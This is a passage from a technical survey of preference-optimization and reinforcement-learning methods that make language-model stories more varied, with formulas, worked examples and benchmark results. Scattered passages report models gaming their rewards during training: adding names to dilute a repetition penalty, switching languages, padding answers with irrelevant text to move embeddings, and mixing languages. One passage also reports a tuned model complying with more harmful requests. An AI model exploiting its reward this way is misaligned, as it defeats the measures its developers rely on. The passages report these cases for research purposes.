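The rewards cover a range of 8 points, so a ρ of 30 per cent gives a margin of 2.4. The first three stories count as good and the last two as poor. DivPO therefore uses the burial story as the chosen response and the dream story as the rejected one, while ordinary DPO would use the friendship story and the fragments. The betrayal story is rarer than the burial story but its reward is too low to count as good. At a ρ of 50 per cent, it would become the chosen story despite its lower reward. At 10 per cent, each group would contain a single story and the pair would be the same as in DPO.

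The chosen story is rare by the model's own probabilities, so training directly counteracts the advantage that common stories get from the reference model. However, no pair here trains the model to avoid the fragments, because they are the rarer of the two poor stories. Lanchantin and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem in one experiment, where they added pairs of random valid and invalid outputs to protect quality.

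### What the 74.6 per cent gain measures

The paper's abstract reports a 74.6 per cent increase in story diversity, measured on a task where models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, write 100 such lists for each of 5,000 titles and built the training pairs from them. To test the trained models, they drew 16 lists for each of 1,000 new titles and counted the different words. With a ρ of 30 per cent, the DivPO model used 74.6 per cent more different words than a model trained with ordinary DPO, and its average reward was 6.4 per cent lower.

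For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model's 16 lists contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times and "global" 10 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

In a second test, which came closer to fiction, the unmodified Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from each list of words. The 16 stories for a title contained 814 different words on average when the lists came from the DivPO model, 708 when they came from the DPO model and 766 when they came from Llama itself. DivPO's lists therefore led to 15 per cent more different words than DPO's and about 6 per cent more than Llama's. Raising ρ to 50 per cent increased the count to 921, but the reward fell below that of all the other versions. The test didn't include stories written by the DivPO model itself, and a count of different words doesn't measure differences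 in plot.

The abstract also gives a gain of 45.6 per cent for invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. This figure is a difference in percentage points, so it understates the relative increase. When both methods kept generating new pairs during training, an average of 54.1 per cent of the details were unique with DivPO, compared with 8.5 per cent with DPO. Invented people are easier to compare than stories because their names either match or don't.

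Other researchers have found smaller gains from DivPO or none. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, applied it to three small chat models and tested them on NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and counts how many are clearly different. The count stayed at about 2.6 for Qwen3 4B and fell slightly for the other two, from 5.6 to 5.2 for Olmo 3 7B and from 5.2 to 5.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured rarity by probability per token, so a text could count as rare because of its wording alone.

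### Pairs matched for length or quality

Another problem with rewarding rarity is that short texts often look more varied. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, applied DivPO's selection rule to five-sentence stories and found that the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. In these stories, both their measure of diversity and the reward model tended to give higher scores to shorter texts. A model trained on such pairs could learn to be brief as well as varied. (Forum votes had the opposite bias before Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs, so the direction depends on the judge.)

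In Diverse-NS, a method from Deshpande and colleagues, the model writes a story containing three given words, then redrafts it with instructions to avoid the repetition the researchers had found in first drafts. The redraft becomes the chosen story if it is more varied than the first draft, has a higher reward, and is within five words of the same length. Its reward must also be at least the median for first drafts. From 200,000 pairs per model, they kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in diversity. They report more varied output on four creative tasks, with small gains or losses in quality. Pairs written by a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model also worked for training the 13-billion-parameter version.

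The redraft can only use ideas that the tuned model can still produce. Samuel and colleagues looked for lost ideas in the base model, with a method called ReDiPO. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the chat model. The chat model rewrote the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their subject, so that training wouldn't favour the base model's rougher prose. After removing unsafe and poor answers, they paired answers with similar rewards and chose the more distinctive one in each pair. They measured distinctiveness as the embedding distance to the nearest other answer in the pool, so a single near-copy gave an answer a low score.

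This raised the number of different answers on NoveltyBench from 2.6 to 6.0 for Qwen3 4B, from 5.6 to 7.4 for Olmo 3 7B and from 5.2 to 7.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most scores for following instructions changed little, although Llama lost about six points on a test of explicit constraints such as length. When prompted for a monster for a game about a child lost underground, the original Qwen model made all ten monsters the spirits of lost children, while the retrained one also produced a stone spider and a watcher made of broken glass.

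Samuel and colleagues used Olmo to test which steps mattered. When they picked the winner of each pair at random, the count was 5.8, barely above the original. Without the rewriting step, it was 6.6. The result is encouraging for short creative answers, but they did not test longer stories, and a story with a new monster can still have a familiar plot.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung and colleagues kept all their pairs and changed the loss. Their training data has several human stories for many of the prompts, so they could calculate how unusual each story was. The deviation of story $i$ among the $n$ stories for a prompt is its average distance from the others:

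$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The distance $d$ compares embeddings of either meaning or style, and a third version combines the two. Chung and colleagues then rescale the deviations so that the most typical story for the prompt has a weight of 0 and the weights add up to $n$. Diversified DPO multiplies each pair's ordinary DPO loss by the weight of the winning story:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\delta_w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

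As before, $h(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the story's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Suppose four stories for the dog prompt have average distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.45 from the others. Their weights are 0, 0.25, 0.63 and 3.13. If the fourth story wins its pair, that pair counts about five times as much as a pair won by the third story. If the first story wins, the pair has no effect on training.

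The weighting only has an effect when a prompt has at least three stories, because two stories are equally far from each other and both get a weight of 1. The median prompt in the training data had two stories, so the method was identical to ordinary DPO for at least half of the prompts, although the remaining prompts supplied most of the stories.

The effect on the best solution is easy to work out. For two stories A and B, with many raters choosing between them, the weighted loss is smallest when

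$$\beta\,[h(A) - h(B)] = (r_A - r_B) + \log\frac{\delta_A}{\delta_B}$$

So the weighting acts like a bonus of $\log \delta$ on each story's reward. If readers like two stories equally but the unusual one has twice the weight of the typical one, at a β of 0.1 the ideal model would raise the odds of the unusual story over the typical one about 1,000-fold. Taken that far, the method would only shift the model's narrow preference from typical stories to odd ones. In practice, training stops well short of this point, and here it made only three passes over pairs that each recorded a single result.

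Chung and colleagues applied the same weight to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which starts from the base model and needs no reference model. Its diversified loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\delta_w\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right)\right]$$

where the odds of a story are its probability divided by one minus that probability. The first term is the SFT loss on the winning story. The second favours the winner over the loser, and $\lambda$, which was 0.25, sets its strength.

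### Results on forum stories

The data came from WritingPrompts and included 95,805 prompts and 421,330 stories averaging about 500 words. In each pair, the story with more upvotes was treated as the better one. Chung and colleagues prioritised pairs with a gap of at least five votes but, unlike Fein and colleagues, didn't correct for how early each story appeared. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured quality with a reward model that predicts upvotes, whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with actual upvotes.

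GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 all had high rewards and low diversity. The human stories had lower rewards but were far more varied. The best diversified model, a Llama trained with the combined weight, came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and was slightly below them in variety of style. Its reward was only slightly lower than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was told to write something unlike its earlier stories.

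The weighting does not fully account for this variety. Chung and colleagues also trained models with ordinary DPO on the same data, and their output was more varied than GPT-4o's, even when GPT-4o had those instructions. Chung and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the range of human stories for each prompt. That would fit Skobelev and colleagues' argument that a fine-tuned model takes on the variety of its training data.

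Embedding distance also rises when a story ignores its prompt, and one of the printed examples suggests that this accounts for some of the diversified model's variety. The prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." In three of GPT-4o's four stories, a loving partner reassures a new king or manager who doubts himself. The diversified model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a diving child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories are certainly different, but going by the one-sentence summaries, the storm and the diving child have little to do with becoming king.

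Chung and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which five of them compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written each set. In comparisons with GPT-4o, they judged that the diversified model's set had the best story 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's set 24 per cent, and they always found the diversified model's set more varied. In comparisons with ordinary DPO, they chose the diversified model over DPO by 50 to 34 per cent for the best story, which was not a significant difference, and by 62 to 26 per cent for variety.

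The judges read summaries because eight full stories would have been too much to compare at once, but a summary can make a badly written or unfinished story look sound. The question about quality also concerned the best story in each set, which gives a varied set an advantage. That is a sensible test for a writer who needs only one good draft, but it is a poor measure of the average story.

Chung and colleagues ran a further comparison that included DivPO and limited the number of stories per prompt. Diversified DPO still produced the most varied output, while DivPO usually had slightly higher rewards. With at most four stories per prompt, the diversified model's quality dropped, perhaps because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced some of the added variety.

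### A re-run with unfinished stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (October 2026) reported a much less favourable result for Chung and colleagues' method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the code Chung and colleagues had released, to compare that method with their own rival method, DivLM. Each model wrote ten stories for each of 100 WritingPrompts prompts, and an LLM judge checked the stories, with simple automatic checks as a backup.

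| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Diversified DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance (human stories: 0.297) | 0.125 | 0.236 |
| Coherent stories | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| Stories that follow the prompt | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Stories without remarks outside the narrative | 96.8% | 39.9% |
| Complete stories | 72.6% | 1.7% |
| Average of the four quality scores | 0.922 | 0.534 |

The embedding distance was the highest in the main comparison, but fewer than 2% of the stories were complete. (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos put the distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are half the usual size.) Average quality stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 when they repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, so sampling luck can't explain the result.

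People also disliked the stories. Three evaluators rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, and the diversified model averaged 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. The comparison included DQO, a reinforcement learning method from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The DQO model's embedding distance was only 0.135, yet its diversity rating of 2.8 was almost as high as the diversified model's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that evaluators may be reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse. The evaluators may also have noticed that some of the measured variety came from stories drifting off the subject.

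Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in quality:

- **Length.** Chung and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, while the re-run allowed 700, or roughly 525 words. An average forum story would barely fit.
- **Data.** The re-run used the human stories for 3,000 prompts, about a thirtieth of the original number. The original model had far more examples from which to learn how to answer a prompt.
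- **Sampling.** Chung and colleagues excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition when they generated stories. The re-run lists only a temperature of 1, and a model is more likely to lose the thread if it can draw very unlikely tokens.
- **Tests.** The original reward model predicted upvotes, and its human judges read summaries. Neither test directly checked whether a story had an ending.

The length limit probably matters, but it can't easily explain a completion rate of 1.7 per cent by itself, because a model that wrote stories of the same lengths as forum writers would still finish many of them within 700 tokens. The limit also appears among the training settings, so the software may have cut off the endings of longer stories before the model could learn from them. The test for completeness is also fairly strict because it requires a clear resolution, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos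 don't report how many human stories would pass.

Training on human text may cause some of these problems regardless of the weighting. For DivLM, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained a version of Llama on short passages from novels, and only 11.1 per cent of the stories it wrote were complete. Most such passages presumably have no ending. Forum writers also add remarks to their stories, such as requests for feedback. Chung and colleagues filtered out moderators' notices but do not describe a filter for these remarks, so a model trained on the stories could learn to add similar ones.

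The re-run has no model trained with plain SFT or ordinary DPO on the same stories, so it can't show whether the diversity weight caused any of the loss in quality. Its quality test also favours DivLM, which was trained on a reward that used most of the same criteria. This bias doesn't explain why the original chat model did so much better than the diversified one, or why human evaluators rated the diversified stories so low.

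Samuel and colleagues found a similar trade-off on more general tasks. They trained Qwen3 4B with diversified DPO on 5,500 of the original prompts and their human stories. The resulting model gave 6.8 different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.9 for ReDiPO trained on the same prompts and 2.6 for the original chat model. But it met the exact constraints in a prompt only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the original model, and it complied with many more harmful requests. A model trained only on forum stories may well lose other skills, which matters less if it is only used to write fiction.

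These two tests confirm that diversified DPO produces varied output, but not that its stories remain good. Both used only a few thousand prompts, so the original quality result could still hold for a model trained on all 95,805. A fair check would be to train models with diversified and ordinary DPO on the full data, allow 2,048 tokens, and have independent readers judge whole stories.

### Weighting for creativity and tagging creative passages

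Variety is only one part of what people mean by creativity. In *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), the weight on each pair is a sum of four scores for the winning response:

$$w = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is diversity, $\nu$ novelty, $\xi$ surprise and $\gamma$ quality, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its score counts. With only the diversity term, the loss is that of diversified DPO. Surprise is high when another language model assigns the response a low probability. Novelty measures how much the spread of meanings among a response's words differs from the spread in other responses. The difference can be in either direction, so a response whose words are unusually similar in meaning would also count as novel.

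Ismayilzada and colleagues also collected over 200,000 human responses to creativity tests, each rated by at least two people, and trained models on 42,058 pairs drawn from the English responses. They report that their models beat GPT-4o on novelty, diversity and surprise while keeping quality high. But the held-out tasks were ones such as short poems, metaphors, sentence completion and new uses for objects, so the result is weak evidence about stories.

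*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later tested this method on stories and compared it with the paper's own method, which uses supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. A base model and a chat model write each training answer together. The chat model handles punctuation and the tokens whose choice is fairly certain, and the base model takes over where many continuations are plausible. Software then puts special markers around the base model's passages. The chat model trains on 12,000 of these marked answers and learns to insert the markers itself, so it can switch to a freer style without a second model.

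These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge estimated how much the plots differed, based on the characters, events and order of events in each story, and scored relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. The writing score, from 1 to 10, comes from the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional edits.

| Version | Embedding distance | Plot difference | Relevance | Writing score |
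|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| Creative Preference Optimization | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| Fine-tuned without markers | 0.444 | 0.523 | 3.42 | 5.85 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Both methods made the plots more varied but the stories less relevant to the prompt. Most of CreativeInstruct's gain in variety also appeared in the version without markers, so the markers seem to matter more for the writing score. It isn't clear why this training data helps so much. When the two models wrote the test stories together, the embedding distance was 0.255, lower than for the chat model alone.

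The benefit was smaller in the largest model, Qwen3 32B, where the plot difference rose only from 0.466 to 0.478 and the writing score fell from 7.39 to 6.32. This model had no public base version, so Sahu and colleagues used training data from an older Qwen model.

In a human evaluation with 50 prompts for five-sentence stories, annotators found CreativeInstruct's sets more creative than the original Llama's in 70.3 per cent of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4 per cent, though the second figure was not significantly more than half. The annotators agreed so little about quality that Sahu and colleagues dropped that question. The improvement is clear in some examples, such as the stories for a prompt about the only person who remembers yesterday. The original model began all three of its printed stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence", while CreativeInstruct's three opened differently.

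### Openings and emotional arcs

Such openings may be harder to vary than these examples suggest. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that types of opening and emotional arcs (how a story's mood rises and falls) became less varied even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that the training data contains unintended preferences for certain patterns, which the model learns to exploit and training then amplifies.

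Diversified DPO has no obvious way to prevent this. Its weights change how strongly the model learns from each pair, but the winner is still the story with more votes. Suppose the forum's popular stories tend to begin with the hero waking up and end on a hopeful note. A winning story that follows this pattern might get a high weight because its subject is unusual, such as a dog that buries a robot. The model would then learn the familiar opening and ending along with the unusual subject.

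DivPO and deviation weights compare only stories for the same prompt, so they also wouldn't discourage a habit that all those stories share. If every dog story in the pool opens with the dog waking up, that opening doesn't make any of them more unusual than the rest. While preparing their data, Deshpande and colleagues noticed that first drafts often began with the same grammatical patterns even when the prompts were different. They instructed the model to avoid those patterns in the redraft, but that works only for a habit that somebody has already spotted.

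## Reinforcement learning that scores a group of stories

A preference dataset usually doesn't change during training, so its pairs can't discourage new habits that the model develops. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new stories, so any new habits appear in the stories being scored. But the reward still has to depend on the whole set, because a story about a dog burying a robot is unusual among nine stories about friendship but not among nine others about burials.

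### Credit within a group

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, and each output gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Like PPO, GRPO makes outputs that score better than expected more probable and the others less probable. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each step and usually the KL penalty.

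GRPO doesn't favour variety by itself. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a paper on mathematics, points out that a common type of solution receives more total credit than a rare one because it appears more often. Suppose a model's ten dog stories include five good ones about friendship, one good one about a burial, and four bad ones. If a good story earns 1 and a bad one 0, every good story has an advantage of 0.82. The friendship plot then receives a total of 4.1, and the burial plot receives 0.82.

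The group does make variety measurable, though, because every step produces several stories for the same prompt. To reward variety in GRPO, each story needs its own bonus, such as its average distance from the others. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains why giving the whole group the same bonus has no effect. The bonus raises the rewards of all ten stories and their average by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same. *SetPO* (2026) uses the amount that each output adds to the variety of its group. These two methods are for agents and reasoning tasks, but the arithmetic is the same for fiction.

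### How DivLM trains a model

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos designed their method, DivLM, for short stories. If a chat model writes nearly the same story ten times, GRPO has few distinct stories to choose from, so DivLM first makes the model's output more varied. The researchers further trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on passages from 150 books, about 18 million tokens, with the genres evenly represented.

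The result writes more varied prose but is poor at following instructions. To restore that skill without another round of fine-tuning, they used the fact that Meta's base and chat versions have the same set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Subtracting one version from the other gives the total change that Meta's post-training made, and DivLM adds back a fraction $s$ of it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fiction}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

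As $s$ grows, the stories follow the prompt more closely, reach an ending more often and contain fewer stray remarks to the user, but they also become more alike. The same change in the weights thus makes the model follow prompts more closely and causes much of the similarity between its stories, at least when the whole change is scaled up or down.

The value of $s$ also determines whether the next phase works. When $s$ was 0.4 or less, the model never stayed above the quality threshold in the reward, so it got little training for variety. When $s$ was 1, the model wrote well from the start, but its range was too narrow to build on. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 worked, and the final model uses 0.6.

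In the second phase, the model writes ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts from WritingPrompts and trains on them with GRPO. An LLM judge, helped by simple automatic checks, decides whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and keeps free of remarks outside the narrative. The quality score $R_{\text{qual}}$ is the share of these three checks that the story passes, or −1 if the text is incoherent, ungrammatical or under 50 words. The variety score $R_{\text{div}}$ counts only if the story passes at least two checks:

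$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{qual}} & \text{if } R_{\text{qual}} < 2/3 \\ R_{\text{qual}} + R_{\text{div}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model therefore gains nothing from variety if its stories are bad. Stories below the threshold still get a higher reward for passing one check than for passing none, so a weak model has something to learn from.

The variety score averages four scores between 0 and 1, for genre, tone, style and names. The judge puts each story into one of nine genres, which the researchers derived from the labels of 10,634 books on Goodreads. It also picks one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy).

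With ten stories and nine genres, the ideal group has one story in every genre and a second story in one of them. If $\xi$ is the number of stories in the group that share a story's genre, the score starts from

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|\xi-1|,\,|\xi-2|)}{8}$$

where 8 is the largest possible gap from the ideal count. Only one genre should have two stories. For each further genre that has two, all the stories in such pairs lose one-ninth of a point. Here are the scores for a group of ten dog stories, with the advantages GRPO would calculate if the stories were equal in every other respect:

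| Genre | Number of stories | Genre score of each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 5 | 0.63 | −1.0 |
| Fantasy | 2 | 0.89 | +0.8 |
| Horror | 2 | 0.89 | +0.8 |
| Romance | 1 | 1.00 | +1.6 |

Training on this group would make the romance more probable and the science fiction less so. But if the ten stories fell into five genres with two in each, every story would score 0.56. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, so the genre score would not push the model toward the four missing genres.

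Names need a different formula because there is no fixed list of them. For each name in a story, DivLM calculates the share of the other stories that also contain it. It averages these shares, subtracts the average from 1 and raises the result to the fifth power. Suppose a story has a dog called Luna and a robot called Bolt, and three of the other nine stories also contain a Luna but none contain a Bolt. The average share is one-sixth, so the score is $(5/6)^5$, or about 0.40. Without the high power, the penalty for a repeated name was too small, and repetition gradually increased again during training.

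An early version of this score was easy to exploit. A repeated name mattered less in a story full of unrepeated ones, so the model learned to add names. Its groups of ten stories had 62 different names on average, compared with 28 for the original chat model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then capped the number of names that could dilute the score. The number of different names fell to 26, with 1.5 repeated names per group, down from 4.7 for the original model. Training also tended to shorten the stories, so the researchers added a penalty for that too.

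### What DivLM changed in the stories

The researchers tested each version on 100 new prompts, with ten stories per prompt. Coverage is the average share of the available categories that appear in the ten stories. The fourth column of figures shows results for a version that went through both phases but used embedding distance as its variety reward.

| Measure | Original chat model | GRPO only | Fiction training only | Rewarded for embedding distance | DivLM |
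|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre coverage | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.319 | 0.382 |
| Tone coverage | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.717 | 0.616 | 0.832 |
| Style coverage | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.684 | 0.539 | 0.801 |
| Name score | 0.581 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.902 |
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Complete stories | 72.6% | 98.6% | 11.1% | 85.0% | 98.5% |

Across ten stories, the original model used about 1.9 of the nine genres, and DivLM used about 3.4. That is a clear gain but still far from the even spread described in the reward.

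Both phases mattered because GRPO alone fixed the unfinished stories but added little variety, while the fiction training made the stories more varied but left most of them without an ending.

The embedding distance between the original model's stories was 42 per cent of the distance between human stories, and for DivLM it was 76 per cent. This is better evidence than the coverage scores because DivLM wasn't trained on embedding distance, while the coverage scores count the same categories that the reward was based on.

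The version trained on embedding distance reached almost the same distance as DivLM, but its tone and style coverage was about the same as the original chat model's and well below that of the fiction-trained model it started from. A model can evidently increase the embedding distance between its stories by changing their subjects and names while telling them all in the same voice. Earlier methods that define variety as embedding distance, including diversified DPO, could have the same weakness.

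In the human evaluation that rated diversified DPO low, DivLM's sets of stories averaged 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for diversity, and their diversity score was well above those of diversified DPO and DQO. The evaluation left out the original chat model, so it doesn't show how much better DivLM's sets seem to readers than the original model's.

On 100 stories, the judge agreed with human annotators on genre 83 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (81 per cent). But the labels don't cover plot, so ten stories with different genres, tones and names could all end with the dog coming home without losing any of the variety reward. The researchers also chose to weight every genre equally, though some readers who ask for a dog on the moon would prefer science fiction to whatever genre is underrepresented.

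The gains were smaller for Gemma 2 9B, the other model they tested. Its embedding distance rose from 42 to 60 per cent of the human level, and its genre coverage rose from 0.224 to 0.312. The researchers had tuned the settings only for Llama, which may explain part of the difference. These were the largest models they tried, and no story could exceed 700 tokens. It is unknown whether the method would help a much larger model or work for stories of several thousand words.

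### A classifier that learns what counts as the same

DivLM's list of categories is specific to fiction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, wanted a measure that would work for any open-ended request. In their method, DARLING, a classifier decides whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. It learned this from pairs that people had labeled, so human annotators ultimately define what counts as different. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and the reward is

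$$r_{\text{DARLING}} = \text{quality} \times \text{diversity}$$

Suppose a group has eight dog stories. Five are about friendship and have a quality of 0.9, two are about a burial and have a quality of 0.7, and one is a jumble of fragments with a quality of 0.1. If quality alone is the reward, the burial stories fall 0.05 below the group's average, so training slightly discourages them. With DARLING, each friendship story differs from three of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.39 (0.9 × 3/7). Each burial story differs from six and gets 0.60 (0.7 × 6/7), which is 0.20 above the new average, while the friendship stories are just below it. The fragments differ from all seven but still get the lowest reward, 0.10 (0.1 × 7/7), because their quality is so low.

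Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, with eight answers to each. They then counted how many of ten answers were different on NoveltyBench:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5.28 | 2.95 |
| GRPO with quality alone | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 4.26 |

For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented the loss of variety that ordinary GRPO would have caused. Only the larger model became clearly more varied than it was before training. DARLING also beat ordinary GRPO on EQ-Bench's creative writing test at both sizes, though the score again comes from an LLM judge. NoveltyBench isn't fully independent either, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's.

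Li and colleagues got much of this result by leaving out the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. If all eight answers are about equally good, their rewards differ mostly by noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns that noise into large advantages. When they kept the division, the smaller model gave only 3.35 different answers. This matters particularly for fiction, where a reward model's scores often don't distinguish between two competent stories.

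The researchers also tried a measure of difference that needs less computation, the share of a text's four-word phrases that appear in no other answer. On NoveltyBench, the model trained with this measure gave 3.59 different answers. In mathematics, the model learned to exploit the measure by switching to another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. The learned classifier is harder to fool, but the published examples suggest that the model trained with it may pad its answers. One prompt asked where to shop for a leather wallet and said that a single suggestion, without the reasoning, would do. The original 70-billion-parameter model replied "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four replies and gave a long list of reasons each time, although the user had declined them. The reward model's tendency to score detailed answers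 higher could be as responsible for this as the diversity reward.

### Measuring a group by volume

Chen and colleagues leave the decision about what counts as different to a ready-made embedding model. Their method, DQO (diversity quality optimization), treats the embeddings of a group's stories as arrows of equal length and measures the volume they span. If $L$ is a table of the similarities between all pairs and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the calculation stable, the variety of the group is $\log\det(L+I)$. Each story's share is the amount by which the score would drop without it:

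$$c_i = \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ is the table with story $i$ left out (and $I$ shrinks to match). Take four stories, two of them with the same embedding and the others at right angles to them and to each other. Each copy has a share of 0.41, and each of the other two has a share of 0.69. Training adds this share, times a chosen weight, to the story's reward. (*Forty Shades of Blue*, discussed below, describes DQO as rewarding every response in a group equally, which is true of its basic objective but not of this working version.)

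A model can raise the average distance between its stories by writing copies, and scoring the group by volume prevents this. Suppose four stories form two pairs of copies whose embeddings point in opposite directions. Their average cosine distance is 1.33, higher than the 1.00 of four stories whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, although the group contains only two different stories. The determinant is lower for the two pairs, at 5, than for the four different stories, at 16.

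In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 replies from each version. With ordinary GRPO, 97 of the replies were Tokyo. A reward for average distance produced four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the replies. The determinant produced 11 cities, and the most common was Budapest, with 45 replies.

The main experiments used very small models. The stories came from a one-billion-parameter model, which had to work a few given words into at most 128 tokens. In the larger re-run by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, DQO's stories were good but hardly more varied than the original chat model's. Their genre coverage was 0.226, and their range of tones was slightly narrower than the chat model's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos took most of the settings from the original experiments, so a higher weight on variety might have achieved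 more, but it could also have lowered quality. When Chen and colleagues made the identity matrix ten times smaller, which strengthens the pressure for variety, answers to general requests became far more varied, but their average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Models trained with DQO can also learn to pad their responses. When the reward checked only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which moved the response's embedding away from the others without lowering its reward. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. A story has no separate final answer, but an odd digression in the middle could also move its embedding away from the others if the reward model didn't penalize it.

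### Numbered roles

All three methods change what the model does by default, which suits someone who wants ten different stories better than someone who wants the single best one. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the variety optional with a method called MoDA, which puts a short line such as "You are role 3" before the prompt. The role numbers have no meaning at first. During training, the model answers each prompt under six roles, and training rewards each answer for differing from the other five, so the roles come to produce different answers. Without the line, the model behaves roughly as it ordinarily would.

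MoDA also uses an embedding model to measure how different answers are, but it scores each answer by its distance to the nearest other answer instead of the average distance. Two near-copies therefore both score close to zero, however far they are from the rest. An answer is rewarded for its distance only if it passes a quality threshold, which varies by prompt. The researchers set each threshold by using a reward model to score five answers that the model wrote before this training. The threshold is therefore lower for hard prompts on which the original model did badly.

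The title comes from a test in which models named a shade of blue 100 times. Qwen3 8B produced about 18 different shades before training and 40 after. The role numbers alone explain only part of such gains, since the trained model's answers were 77 per cent further apart than an untrained model's with the same role lines. On NoveltyBench, the average embedding distance rose from 0.224 to 0.470 and the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47.

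Those figures are for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. With reasoning, the distance rose much more, from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. On another set of open-ended prompts, the distance reached 0.909, so answers to the same prompt had almost nothing in common. Some answers probably no longer addressed the prompt, but we can't tell from the paper, which for that set reports accuracy on general tests such as mathematics instead of the quality of the answers.

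Answers that differ between roles can still share a habit. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, including four with "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). Without penalties, the model also used cruder ways to vary its answers, such as mixing languages. *Forty Shades of Blue* penalizes mixing languages, excessive length and mentioning the role number. Its tests include short creative requests, such as a metaphor about time, but no stories as long as those DivLM writes.

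### Rewarding something other than the story

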